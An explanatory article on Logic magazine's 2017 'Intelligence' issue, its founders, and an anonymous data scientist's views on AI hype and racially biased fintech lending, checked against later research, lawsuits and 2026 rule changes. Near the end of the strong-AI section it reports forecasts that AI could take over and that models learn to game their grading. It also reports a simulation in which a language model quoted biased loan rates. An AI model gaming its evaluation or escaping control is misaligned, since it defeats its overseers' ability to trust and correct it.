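# Logic Magazine's First Issue, "Intelligence" (2017), and What It Said About Artificial Intelligence

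## What was the first issue of Logic, and why was it made?

Logic is a small American print magazine about technology, launched in San Francisco in early 2017 by four editors and a designer. Its first issue, "Intelligence", had a print run of 500 copies and came out in the first months of Donald Trump's first presidency. It contains essays on brain scanning, programming, medicine and other subjects, along with a long interview with an anonymous data scientist about artificial intelligence (AI).

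Leonard's *A New Tech Magazine For A New Movement* dates the magazine's founding to 2016, while CLMP's *Logic Magazine*, a directory entry, gives 2017. Both dates are defensible, because the editors decided to start the magazine in 2016 and had copies of the first issue by March 2017. In *hello world*, the letter that opens the issue, Fingal, Hartsock and colleagues wrote that Trump's election, which came after their decision, made them wonder whether to bother. Litseen's *Logic Magazine* advertised a public event on March 15, 2017, to celebrate the issue with three of its contributors. The editors had to turn almost 30 people away from the San Francisco launch, according to Harvard Magazine's *Logic Is a Little Magazine That Asks Big Questions* (2017).

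### The editors and their money

All four editors had studied at Harvard, and three of them came from the technology industry. Ben Tarnoff had moved to San Francisco for an engineering job, and also wrote about technology and politics for the Guardian and the socialist magazine Jacobin. Jim Fingal had come to the Bay Area for an internship at a literary magazine, The Believer, and left to join a friend's music recommendation company. Christa Hartsock was a developer fellow at Code for America, a nonprofit that works on government software. The fourth editor, Moira Weigel, is married to Tarnoff. She was finishing a doctorate in comparative literature and film at Yale, had published a book on the invention of dating, and had noticed her writing turning increasingly to technology. Weigel credited Hartsock with much of the magazine's supply of articles, because Hartsock brought in writers from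 local feminist coding networks.

The opening letter has five signatures, though, the fifth being Xiaowei Wang's. The Stanford Daily's *Be shameless* (2021), a report on a talk by the four editors, names Wang as the art director and as a founder alongside them. In June 2017 the newsletter 5it (2017) had counted four cofounders, "with creative direction by" Wang. So Wang helped found the magazine but was its designer, not one of its editors, which is why Harvard Magazine could count four.

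The editors paid for the first issue out of their savings. More than 60 percent of the money went to writers. Fingal told Harvard Magazine this was a political choice, since all four editors had worked for publications that expected people to write for exposure. The payments were probably still modest. At $15 a copy, the price in the magazine's online store in later years, selling 500 copies would bring in $7,500 before printing and postage.

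Weigel and the other editors studied the business models of other small magazines and concluded, against their expectations, that only a printed product would make theirs sustainable. They considered copying n+1, a literary magazine that put its articles online in stages after the print issue came out. They also registered as a nonprofit and planned a Kickstarter campaign for a short book, *Tech Against Trump*, about resistance to the president among technology workers. They hoped to pay at least one editor to work full time, but in 2017 everyone involved still had another job.

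Print kept the magazine going but did not pay for a staff. Four years and twelve issues later, none of the editors on the Stanford panel worked at Logic full time. Abdurahman and Wang (2022), in *Logic(s)*, wrote that the core team was mostly unpaid, that burnout was a constant worry, and that subscriptions were the only source of revenue. In January 2023 Wang and the editor J. Khadijah Abdurahman took over the magazine, renamed it Logic(s) and relaunched it as a Black, Asian and queer technology magazine, with support from Columbia University's Incite Institute and money from foundations. The partnership with Incite has since ended. Incite's *Logic(s) Magazine* page dates it to 2023–2025, and the editors announced their exit and appealed for donations in Logic(s)'s *Issue 23*. That issue, "Land", is the newest on the print page of the Logic(s) store, which carries a 2025 copyright notice.

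### The manifesto

*Disruption*, a short manifesto by Logic's editors, explains why the world needed another magazine. It opens by complaining that critics denounce technology from their iPhones, enthusiasts promise that it will fix everything, and the press prints gadget reviews indistinguishable from advertising. The editors admit that all this bores them but that they cannot stop watching it.

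They say most writing about technology is "shallow and pointless," and they blame incentives rather than individuals. In their account, a company's communications team gives a reporter a charming anecdote about the founder. It explains nothing about the company, but the reporter uses it because they are overworked, badly paid and due to file by the end of the day. The reporter's editor needs a story that people will share, which in practice often means a caricature.

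The editors wrote that caricature makes every technology either heroic or heinous, including AI: "the robots will either free us from drudgery or destroy civilization." They said caricature also reduces the industry to a few stock characters, such as the boy genius, the token woman and the fascist billionaire. Years later, in her interview with Leonard, Weigel recalled that a reader of the press before 2016 might have thought about five people worked in Silicon Valley. She said Logic was meant to fill a gap somewhere between TechCrunch, a news site about startups, and Jonathan Franzen, a novelist known for his hostility to internet culture.

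Next the editors argue that the subject belongs to everyone. They describe an imagined reader who uses software to find a home, a date and a babysitter, and whose children later use an app to manage their parent's decline in old age. Such a person is an insider because they use the technology all day, and an outsider because they have no say in how it works. The editors place themselves in the same position, which they think is a good one for observing and describing a system.

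The editors then explain the magazine's name. In the social sciences, they write, a "logic" is the set of rules that govern how groups of people operate, while for engineers it is the rules that govern paths to a goal. In ordinary speech it means something like being reasonable. The editors leave it to the reader to connect these meanings, but their closing questions suggest how. They ask how the tools work, which is an engineer's question. They also ask about groups of people and their interests: who finances and builds the tools, how people use them, whom they make richer or poorer, and which futures they open up or shut off. The magazine seems to intend to take both kinds of question seriously, which would mean treating the code and the money behind it as parts of one system. The editors end the manifesto by saying that they are not looking for answers.

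The manifesto offers little evidence about journalism. It is satire, and it mentions TechCrunch but discusses no articles. There was good reporting on the industry, such as John Carreyrou's exposé of the blood-testing company Theranos, which began in the Wall Street Journal in October 2015. But the editors wrote "most," and a few strong investigations do not refute a claim about most coverage. Abdurahman and Wang made the same criticism in 2022, writing that technology journalism had grown out of product reviews and largely mirrored the industry it covered at the time of the launch. Wang had signed the 2017 letter, so this is not an independent opinion. The manifesto's account of incentives holds up better, because it describes a mechanism that readers can look for in any given story.

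It also implies a remedy. If the trouble starts with anecdotes from communications teams, an editor can bypass those teams and ask the people who do the work. In its mission statement, as published by CLMP, the magazine promises to give "rank-and-file tech workers" a voice and to end the wall between the industry and everyone else. Anonymous interviews suit that purpose well because the speakers need no permission from an employer and have no reputation to improve, although readers can't check who they are.

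### Trump and the opening letter

The letter is much angrier than the manifesto. Its title, "hello world," is the message that a beginner's first computer program traditionally displays. Fingal and colleagues ask why anyone should publish a magazine about technology "in the age of Trump," and give two reasons. The first is that they refuse to let the president take up all of their attention. The second is that they think the election showed that many people who claimed to understand the world did not, so the country had to stop having stupid conversations about important things. They also blame automation and social media for part of Trump's rise, and call for tools to "disrupt and dismantle" the president's agenda.

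This is in tension with a manifesto that disclaims answers. The people involved have since described the magazine's politics in different ways. Weigel told Leonard that she did not think of Logic as an activist publication with a line to push, and that its editors and contributors shared a set of questions. But Abdurahman and Wang credited the founders with a commitment to an anti-capitalist framework. Tarnoff's recollection may reconcile the two accounts. In a conversation with the editors of Reboot, a technology newsletter, he said that when they started in early 2017 he had more of a taste for polemic that pointed toward a particular solution. He had since lost interest in knowing the conclusion in advance, though his basic political commitments had not changed. The conversation survives in a data set on Hugging Face. The first issue dates from that earlier period, so readers can expect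 essays that argue for a position.

### What the issue held, and what AI meant in 2017

Logic's store page for *Issue 1* lists seven pieces: Ava Kofman on consumer brain scanners, the interview with the data scientist, Tim Hwang on how the online crowd lost its reputation for wisdom, Juan Llamas-Rodriguez on the automation of border enforcement, a roundtable of four mental health professionals on technology and their patients, Miriam Posner on the status of women in programming, and Conrad Amenta on software that turns doctors into data entry clerks. "Intelligence" was a loose theme that included brains, crowds and feelings. Only the interview is mainly about AI. It runs in four installments, "Introduction," "Deep Learning," "FinTech" (short for financial technology) and "The Future."

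In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind lab, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, four games to one. Otherwise, most people encountered AI through the voice assistants on their phones, promises of self-driving cars, and warnings from public figures such as Elon Musk that it might one day threaten humanity.

Nearly all of this relied on machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data and uses them to make predictions, instead of following rules written by hand. To make a spam filter by hand, a programmer could write a rule that blocks any message containing the words "free money", then add more rules as spammers adapt. With machine learning, the programmer collects thousands of messages that people have already marked as spam or not spam, and an algorithm finds which combinations of words tend to go with each label. The resulting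 filter can then score new messages. The quality of its examples limits how well it works, and it will pick up whatever regularities they contain, including ones the programmer would not have chosen.

A neural network is a machine-learning model made of layers of units. The input, such as a photograph, is a long list of numbers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies those numbers by its own adjustable numbers, called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. Each later layer does the same with the previous layer's results, and the last layer gives an output, such as a probability that the photograph shows a cat. Training starts with more or less random weights, so the first outputs are useless. For each example, an algorithm compares the output with the correct answer, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and shifts every weight slightly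 in the direction that would have reduced it. After enough repetitions, the network usually does well on new examples too. Deep learning is the same method with many layers. AlphaGo used deep networks to identify promising moves and evaluate positions, together with a search through possible continuations of the game.

"Data science" is a vaguer term for the use of statistics and machine learning on large data sets, and the data scientist in Logic discusses at length what it covers. In the interview, "strong AI" means AI with human-level general ability, which could switch between tasks as a person does. (Philosophers use the phrase differently, for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind.) Logic's interviewer asked whether most people who hear "artificial intelligence" think of strong AI, and the data scientist agreed, saying they picture the kind in the movies.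 AlphaGo was not strong AI, because it could only play Go. *Why most data scientists are frauds, according to a data scientist* (2017), an excerpt from the interview in The Next Web, dates the conversation to November 2016, eight months after AlphaGo's match.

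## What did the anonymous data scientist say about AI hype and danger?

Logic identified its interviewee only as "a veteran data scientist." According to the magazine's introduction, copied by the blog Climateer Investing in *The Smart, the Stupid, and the Catastrophically Scary* (2019), the interviewers and the data scientist talked for hours in November 2016 over beer and Chinese food, on subjects from neural networks to algorithmic racism. The transcript was far too long for one article, so the editors split it into four installments and spread them through the issue. Online, they published the four together under the title the blog later reused.

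Most of the interview's readers probably found it after the 500 printed copies were gone. The Next Web, a technology news site, ran an excerpt from "Introduction" on December 28, 2017, and one from "FinTech" the next day, under the headline *The future of FinTech is racist, according to this anonymous data scientist*. In November 2018 the blogger Roland Tanglao quoted the interview in a post also titled *The Smart, the Stupid, and the Catastrophically Scary*, and resolved to read every back issue of Logic. Climateer Investing's post followed in February 2019. The account below is based on these excerpts, so it does not cover "Deep Learning" or "The Future."

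### Frauds and founders

Logic began by asking whether the interviewee identified as a data scientist. The interviewee replied that the people most confident in calling themselves data scientists are nearly all frauds, with only a little exposure to real work. The Next Web broadened this to "most data scientists" in its headline. The headline had some basis, because the interviewee also said that much of the field consists of people who "got PhDs in the wrong thing" and then wanted a job. But the interviewee gave no numbers and was talking about their own competitors.

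It is also hard to say which degree would have been the right one. According to *The Data Science Handbook*, DJ Patil, who helped to popularize the job title, earned a doctorate in applied mathematics and then spent nearly a decade researching meteorology. Universities offered almost no doctorates in data science at the time, so a degree in another subject is weak evidence of fraud.

The data scientist saw the same pattern in companies that claimed to be building strong AI. According to the data scientist, the founders always have strong technical credentials in a field close to AI, such as physics or electrical engineering, and are confident because they have not yet seen enough failure. The data scientist said that no one with a doctorate in AI starts such a company, because they lose the ambition after years of building bad models and watching robots fall over.

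The description "no person with a PhD in AI" fits some companies. Dileep George, who cofounded the strong-AI startup Vicarious in 2010, had a doctorate in electrical engineering. But the claim was wrong about the two best-known organizations in the field, both founded before the interview. Shane Legg cofounded DeepMind in 2010, two years after finishing a doctorate at the University of Lugano with a thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence*. Ilya Sutskever, who cofounded OpenAI in 2015, had written his doctoral thesis at Toronto on training neural networks, under Geoffrey Hinton.

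The data scientist's narrower claim, that nobody with such a doctorate would claim to know the secret of human-level AI, holds up better, because neither organization quite claimed to know it. OpenAI's launch announcement said it was hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach. OpenAI was a nonprofit in 2016, so DeepMind is the clearer counterexample to the broader claim. DeepMind's third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, had no doctorate, and Demis Hassabis had one in cognitive neuroscience, so the observation about neighboring fields was partly right even about DeepMind.

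The data scientist's conclusion from that observation has held up less well. In 2020 a group at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan, a theoretical physicist, showed that language models' prediction errors fall along smooth curves as developers add data, computing power and adjustable weights. That finding gave companies a reason to spend heavily on larger models. Kaplan later cofounded Anthropic with Dario Amodei, whose doctorate was in biophysics. Their physics backgrounds did not stop either of them from understanding what neural networks could do, and physicists are trained to look for simple laws in noisy measurements.

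### Why an honest seller likes hype

The data scientist also offered a kinder view of their profession, which they called a bit contrarian. They said data science is very good marketing. They tried not to sell fraudulent solutions, and said hype had made this easier because a customer who hears "big data machine learning" already wants it, so the seller no longer has to explain a complicated series of mathematical operations.

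Tanglao's post preserves two sentences that The Next Web cut. In them, the data scientist says that having "a thing with a label" is good for them professionally, but that there is still a lot of ridiculous hype around the discipline. The admission makes the complaint about hype more believable, since someone who earns a living from the label has a reason to protect it. It also points to a problem the data scientist did not spell out. Honest and dishonest sellers alike can use the label to avoid explaining the mathematics, and a customer who buys on the label can't tell them apart.

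In the "FinTech" installment, for example, the data scientist said that automated investment advisers use a reasonable formula to divide money between stocks and bonds. The data scientist thought it was a sign of a bubble that customers accepted this as AI.

The psychologist Gary Marcus also noticed the relabeling. In a 2016 Edge conversation, *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions*, he recalled that researchers had stopped saying they worked on AI when it was out of fashion. Now people who two years earlier would have said "I do statistics" claimed to do AI. Marcus thought the money was going in the wrong direction, toward deep learning and big data. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), the statistician David Donoho complained that data science had "no corporate PR" and that AI was getting credit for a decade of progress that belonged to data science. The anonymous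 data scientist had called data science itself good marketing. The two may disagree, but it seems more likely that AI had replaced data science as the more marketable label by 2023.

### Three definitions and a disputed invention

When asked how data science, machine learning and AI differ, the data scientist said data science was closest to statistics and called machine learning "predictive optimization." The fields differ mostly in purpose. A statistician studying lung cancer may want to know how much smoking raises the risk and how certain that estimate is. A machine-learning engineer with the same records adjusts a model until its predictions for new patients are as accurate as possible, and may not care which variable made them accurate. The methods overlap a lot, and the data scientist admitted that "data science" is a shifty term.

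The data scientist did not really define AI, but said that "yahoos and Elon Musk types" who expect robots to kill everyone had increasingly hijacked the term. That describes who was using the term, but it doesn't explain how to classify AlphaGo, which its makers and nearly everyone else called AI. Textbooks usually treat machine learning as a branch of AI, and by that definition the data scientist was working in AI.

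They also mentioned a venture capitalist friend who had become famous for coining "machine intelligence," a phrase they could not distinguish from the other two. The phrase dates back at least to the 1960s, when Donald Michie was editing a series of research volumes called *Machine Intelligence* at Edinburgh.

The credit for "data science" also needs correcting. As far as the data scientist knew, Jeff Hammerbacher invented the term at Facebook. But the computer scientist Peter Naur had used it in a book in 1974, and the statistician William Cleveland published a plan for a discipline called data science in 2001. Hammerbacher, who was the founding manager of Facebook's data team and later cofounded the software company Cloudera, according to The Ideaspace's *Scientist Jeff Hammerbacher on what gets measured*, has a claim only to the job title "data scientist." *The Data Science Handbook* credits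 him and Patil, then at LinkedIn, with coining that title. *Data Science from 1963 to 2012* (2023) dates this to around 2008, but says only that the two "are said to have coined" it.

The early history of the job title supports the data scientist's larger point, though. In October 2008 Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, told an interviewer that the "sexy job" of the next ten years would be statistician. Bloggers picked up the remark when it came out on New Year's Day 2009. One wrote of "statisticians or data geeks," and another, Nathan Yau, wrote of data scientists. The New York Times still ran its article about the trend under the headline "For Today's Graduate, Just One Word: Statistics." Three years later Patil and Thomas Davenport called data scientist the sexiest job of the century in the Harvard Business Review.

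### What large data sets add

The data scientist did think there was a real subject behind the hype. If nobody were making money from it, they said, data science would be the study of data sets large enough to show how variables interact. Many variables are informative only in combination.

Suppose a website tests a new headline and a new photograph, showing each to a random half of its visitors. Visitors click when exactly one of the two is new, and never otherwise. An analyst who looks only at the headline finds that half of visitors click whether it is old or new, so the headline appears not to matter. The same is true of the photograph. But an analyst who looks at both can predict every click. Real data are never this neat, but weaker versions of the effect are common.

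The difficulty is the number of combinations. The data scientist said that N variables have "N-squared potential correlations" and N-cubed three-way interactions, which is roughly how the counts grow. Each variable can pair with N − 1 others, but this counts every pair twice, so the exact number of pairs is N(N − 1)/2. By the same reasoning, there are N(N − 1)(N − 2)/6 triples. A data set with 100 variables has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and one with 1,000 variables has 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million triples.

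A small data set may have too few examples of each combination of variables. Ten yes-or-no variables can combine in 1,024 ways, so 10,000 records leave about ten for each combination. A small data set also makes coincidences hard to rule out. If an analyst tests all 161,700 triples at the usual 5 percent threshold, about 8,000 will look significant even if none has a real effect. The analyst can use a much stricter threshold, but then needs more records to detect real interactions.

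"The only way you can solve that is by having massive amounts of data," the data scientist said, which is too strong. By a standard calculation, correcting for all 161,700 tests takes four to five times as many records as a single test, for the same chance of finding an effect of a given size. Interactions tend to be weaker than the effects of single variables, which raises the requirement further, since an effect half as large needs four times the data. But statisticians can need less data if they assume that most interactions are close to zero.

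A neural network's units combine many inputs at once, so nobody has to list the triples and test them. But people often cannot tell which combinations the network has found. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable* describes a network that was trained on an insurance company's customer records and that its builders could not explain to the client.

### Strong AI and killer robots

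The data scientist said that people who have watched real robots fall over avoid the term "AI" because the public takes it to mean the kind in movies. They think "We are nowhere near that," while people with less experience say that is exactly what they are building. The data scientist added that AI had fallen short of what was promised since computing began.

Much of this was fair as a description of 2016. At the finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US military competition held in June 2015, some of the world's most advanced robots fell over while trying to open doors, and the videos were very popular. No system at the time could switch between kinds of work as a person does. The history was mostly right too. *The Rise of AI* describes the disappointments between the 1970s and the mid-2000s as a series of "AI winters," when money and interest dried up.

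But the same article describes a spectacular change after 2005, as deep learning began to succeed. By the time of the interview, neural networks had transformed speech and image recognition. The mathematics magazine Plus counted AlphaGo's victory in March 2016 as a significant advance, and Google began moving its public translation service to neural networks that September. So AI was no longer constantly under-delivering, and a robot falling over was poor evidence about software, which can work without a body.

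The data scientist's "nowhere near" holds up less well against evidence from 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours and found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. These are mostly software tasks, and the longest horizons come from tasks with checkable answers, so the result does not establish strong AI in the interview's sense, but it does make "nowhere near" very hard to defend now. The data scientist had good evidence of how far AI was from human ability in 2016, but could not have learned from watching models fail how quickly that gap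 would close.

The remark about yahoos was mistaken even at the time. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers who had published at the field's leading conferences. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Legg had gone further in 2011, calling AI his number one risk for the century. These researchers had built many bad models themselves, and their worry was not about robots in particular.

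Forbes Australia reported similar warnings from the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, saw a high risk that AI would take over within three years. He worried that training rewards high scores more than real help, and that models are learning to game the grading. Hinton told the same audience that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to control it. These are forecasts, and nobody can check Christiano's until 2029. But Hinton earned a doctorate in artificial intelligence from Edinburgh in 1978 and worked on neural networks through decades when they mostly disappointed. The data scientist's theory implies that someone with that background would be the least likely to raise the alarm.

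The best defense of the data scientist is that one of the most experienced people in the field shared their view. When Hinton left Google in 2023, he said he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, so in 2016 he also thought it was a long way off. He changed his mind after seeing what the newer models could do.

The excerpts don't explain the phrase "catastrophically scary" in the interview's title. In them, the data scientist uses "scary" only once, about lending models that reproduce society's existing discrimination.

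## Was the interview right that lending algorithms would discriminate?

In the "FinTech" installment, the data scientist predicted that companies using machine learning to make loans would discriminate by race, intentionally or not, and that a court would hear a case about it within ten years. The data scientist was right about how such discrimination could happen, and lenders did end up in court. But later research doesn't support the data scientist's certainty that all of these companies were racist. Some studies have found less discrimination by algorithms than by people.

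### The argument

The installment starts with automated investment advisers and their formula, but the data scientist was much more worried about lenders. Companies such as SoFi and Earnest, which both refinanced student loans, promised to use new kinds of data to judge borrowers better than a traditional credit score could.

A former employee of another such company had told the data scientist about its plan to use applicants' social media profiles. People worried that the company would look for evidence of late-night drinking. But according to the data scientist, it dropped the plan because a lender can infer whether an applicant is Black from the names of the applicant and their friends on a profile.

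Deleting race from the data does not remove the problem. The data scientist said that in credit models the percentage of Black residents in a zip code can matter more than a borrower's debt-to-income ratio. If the analyst removes that percentage, variables that correlate with it remain, as do variables that correlate with those. The data scientist compared this to an investor who sells their shares in oil companies and must then decide whether to also sell their shares in the firms that service oil fields.

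The data scientist concluded that people should presume any such lender "incredibly racist" until it produced "mountains of evidence otherwise." They also thought that much of the new lenders' opportunity came from discrimination, because regulators vetted small lenders less closely than large ones. SoFi, for example, refinanced the loans of people who had gone to good colleges. The data scientist doubted that SoFi had set out to be racist but guaranteed that its lending was racist, and offered no figures from the company.

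### How a lender can discriminate without seeing race

A protected class is a group defined by a trait that the law forbids lenders to hold against applicants, such as race, sex, religion or age. A proxy variable is a permitted input that carries information about a forbidden one. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants from racial group A live in zip code X and 20 live in zip code Y, while the reverse is true of 100 applicants from racial group B. A lender that approves everyone in X and nobody in Y will approve 80 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B without seeing anyone's race.

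The data scientist asked how far down the chain of correlated variables a regulator should go. Suppose the regulator bans zip codes, and the lender switches to the supermarket where each applicant shops, which matches the zip code for nine people in ten. The lender now approves 74 percent of group A and 26 percent of group B, so the gap has shrunk only from 60 points to 48. Replacing the supermarket with another variable that matches it equally well would still leave a gap of about 38 points. A model with hundreds of inputs can also combine many weak proxies into a strong one.

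A gap like this does not prove that the lender broke the law. US courts have recognized two kinds of lending discrimination. Disparate treatment means basing a decision on a protected trait. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking rule that harms a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) explains how courts have tested for disparate impact. The plaintiff must identify a particular practice that causes a statistically significant disparity. The lender must then show that the practice is necessary for a legitimate purpose, and the only purpose courts have accepted is judging creditworthiness.

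In the example, the lender has no defense if people in Y repay as reliably as people in X. But suppose 5 percent of borrowers in X and 15 percent in Y default, regardless of group. The lender then has a business reason for its rule, even though the rule turns away 80 members of group B, 68 of whom would have repaid. The lender might have identified many of those 68 by looking at each applicant's income and debts. By presuming racism, the data scientist skips this part of the inquiry.

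### Can a mortgage app tell where the house is?

The data scientist offered mortgages as an extreme alternative. They said that Rocket Mortgage, which lends through an app, isn't legally allowed to know where a house is, and that a federal agency has to vet its algorithm.

The first claim is wrong. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act generally requires large mortgage lenders to report the property's census tract and the applicant's race, ethnicity and sex for each application. A lender also needs the address to value the house and register the mortgage. The law does forbid lenders from redlining, which means marking down a neighborhood because of its racial makeup. The data scientist may have confused this ban with a ban on knowing the location.

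The second claim is mostly wrong too, because no federal agency has to approve every mortgage lender's model. Many lenders do run applications through software from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-controlled companies that buy mortgages, and the data scientist may have had that software in mind.

### Who is responsible for what the algorithm does?

The interviewer brought up *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), in which Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician and former hedge-fund analyst, argues that algorithms look objective but often reinforce existing inequities. The data scientist agreed but, as a mathematician, was offended by the idea that the machines were doing something wrong. The data scientist called algorithms "literally amoral" and said they optimize whatever people tell them to. When the interviewer suggested that the machines were describing society, the data scientist said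 they were doing exactly that.

O'Neil and the data scientist agree that software has no intentions, and they differ mainly over whom to blame. The data scientist blamed society, while O'Neil blamed the people who build and use the system. In Light's *When Algorithms Work Against Us* (2016), an interview about the book, she said that she embeds her own values in every algorithm she builds, and that companies point to an algorithm to distance themselves from responsibility.

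O'Neil's argument is stronger, because the lender, not society, chooses what the model predicts and what data it is trained on. The target could be default, profit or the decisions of the lender's past loan officers. A model trained on those decisions will reproduce the officers' judgments, including their prejudices, and may be poor at predicting who repays. The lender's own records also show repayment only for the people it approved. The data scientist partly conceded the point by saying "we're telling them to optimize," but "we" doesn't distinguish a lender's engineers from the applicants they reject.

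The data scientist and O'Neil were closer on remedies. The data scientist imagined a federal regulator examining the algorithm and its inputs every time anyone is assessed for anything, and called this an extreme. O'Neil hoped a new agency would audit only the kinds of algorithms that matter most, since she thought auditing all of them was infeasible. She also admitted that evidence of harm was hard to find, because people often do not know that a secret score has counted against them.

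### What researchers have measured

The best evidence on mortgages comes from loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guarantee. If a borrower defaults, these companies bear the loss, and they charge the lender a fee that depends mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. Two borrowers in the same cell of the fee table pose the same credit risk to the lender, so default risk can't explain a difference in their interest rates.

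Using this method, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues found in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2019) that Black and Latino borrowers paid 7.9 basis points more in interest on loans to buy a home. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so this comes to about $240 in the first year of a $300,000 loan. *Black Loans Matter* (2020), a paper on making lending models fairer, gives the gap for algorithmic lenders as 5.3 basis points. The 2019 version of *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* also estimated that discrimination had led lenders to reject at least 740,000 minority applications between 2009 and 2015, but found no discrimination in approvals by fintech lenders.

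The published version, *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022), was less favorable to algorithms. It found that fintech lenders' interest-rate gaps were similar to other lenders' on mortgages backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The gaps were smaller only on some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration. Across all lenders, the extra interest cost minority borrowers more than $450 million a year.

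A comparison outside the mortgage market favors automation more clearly. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) describes work by Butler and colleagues on people who applied for a car loan and a higher credit card limit in the same year. They found strong racial discrimination in car loans, where applicants deal with a person, and none in credit cards, where decisions tend to be automated. The two products differ in other ways, so automation may not fully explain the result.

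Coots and colleagues came closest to studying the kind of company the data scientist had in mind. They obtained records of 79,251 personal loans made in 2019 through a fintech platform that approved and priced loans without human intervention. If a lender prices risk accurately, loans to different groups should be about equally profitable, and a group whose loans are unusually profitable is probably paying too much for its level of risk. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7 percent a year, against 8.3 to 8.8 percent for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to women returned 9.1 percent and loans to men 8.3 percent.

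Relative to risk, the platform underpriced loans to Black borrowers and overpriced loans to women. The data scientist had predicted the opposite about race, but the result supports the broader warning that a model can treat groups differently even when the trait isn't one of its inputs. The platform withheld its risk scores, so the researchers built a similar model from the same inputs. Their model underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and overestimated how often women would. These errors also count against the claim that such machines simply describe society.

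Adding race and gender to the model would have corrected both errors, but fair lending law forbids it. The change would also have reduced approvals of Black applicants by 3 percentage points and raised their average interest rate by 0.8 points.

The audit covered one platform and did not test whether it unfairly refused people loans. Lenders generally may not ask about race outside the mortgage market, so the platform estimated it from names and addresses. The data scientist had warned about much the same inference, but here it was used to check for discrimination.

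Language models are a newer source of the problem. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), researchers prompted a model to act as a white loan officer. It quoted Black applicants rates 21 basis points higher under one version of the prompt, but only 2 under another. This was a simulation with no real lender, but it suggests that small choices by a builder can matter a great deal.

The evidence therefore supports testing each lender's model more than judging them all together. The economist Jann Spiess told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that a regulator can run an algorithm on simulated applicants before anyone uses it, which is impossible with a human loan officer.

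### Did the court case arrive?

The data scientist predicted a court case within ten years, a period that ended in November 2026, and said they would not be surprised if SoFi lost a discrimination case. SoFi faced a class action in May 2020, but it concerned immigration status rather than race. The plaintiffs said SoFi had refused them loans because they were not citizens or unconditional permanent residents. Some were protected from deportation under DACA, a program for people who came to the country as children, and others had temporary green cards.

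*Lender Must Face DACA Holder's Discrimination Suit In Court* (Doherty, 2021) reports that in April 2021 a federal judge refused to send the case to private arbitration and allowed the civil rights claim to go ahead. SoFi had argued that it did not discriminate against noncitizens because it lent to some of them, but the judge found no support for that distinction in the statute. The parties then settled, and in *Juarez v. Social Finance, Inc* (2022) the court gave preliminary approval to a deal in which SoFi would pay $155,000 into a fund for an estimated 690 people, besides other costs. The judge had not found SoFi liable, and the dispute was about an open eligibility rule, not a hidden proxy.

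Earnest's case is much closer to the prediction. In July 2025 the company agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The office alleged that Earnest's model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, and that this penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. It also alleged that Earnest had trained models on arbitrary human decisions and had failed to test them for disparate impact. It separately alleged that Earnest had a rule that automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status. Earnest agreed to stop using the college default rate and the immigration rule.

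The college default rate is a good example of a proxy variable, and the data scientist had worried about SoFi's preference for good colleges for the same reason. But Earnest might have argued that the rate helps predict repayment, and no judge ruled on that. The settlement was an assurance of discontinuance, which DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025) describes as a substitute for a court order.

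In December 2023, borrowers sued Navy Federal Credit Union, alleging that its partly automated underwriting harmed mortgage applicants from racial minorities. A federal judge in Virginia allowed the disparate-impact claim to proceed in May 2024. So the forecast of a court case came true, although the ruling did not decide whether the credit union had discriminated.

### Federal rules in 2026

The data scientist thought the law might have to change, and in 2026 it changed in a way that reduced scrutiny of lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers nearly all lending. On April 22 it published a rule stating that the act does not allow disparate-impact claims. The rule, which took effect on July 21, removed a test of lending practices' effects that dated from 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity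 Act Protections*. It followed a 2025 executive order against disparate-impact enforcement. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed.

The CFPB argued that the act's wording, unlike the Fair Housing Act's, does not permit a test based on effects. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that intentional discrimination remains illegal and that the agency now looks for direct evidence of it. Under that approach, the CFPB would be unlikely to act against the lender in the zip code example unless someone could show that the lender chose zip codes because of race.

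Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations filed the first in May, Consumer Finance Monitor reported. Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, help lenders test their models for bias, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group filed the second in October, according to a press release from their lawyers (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

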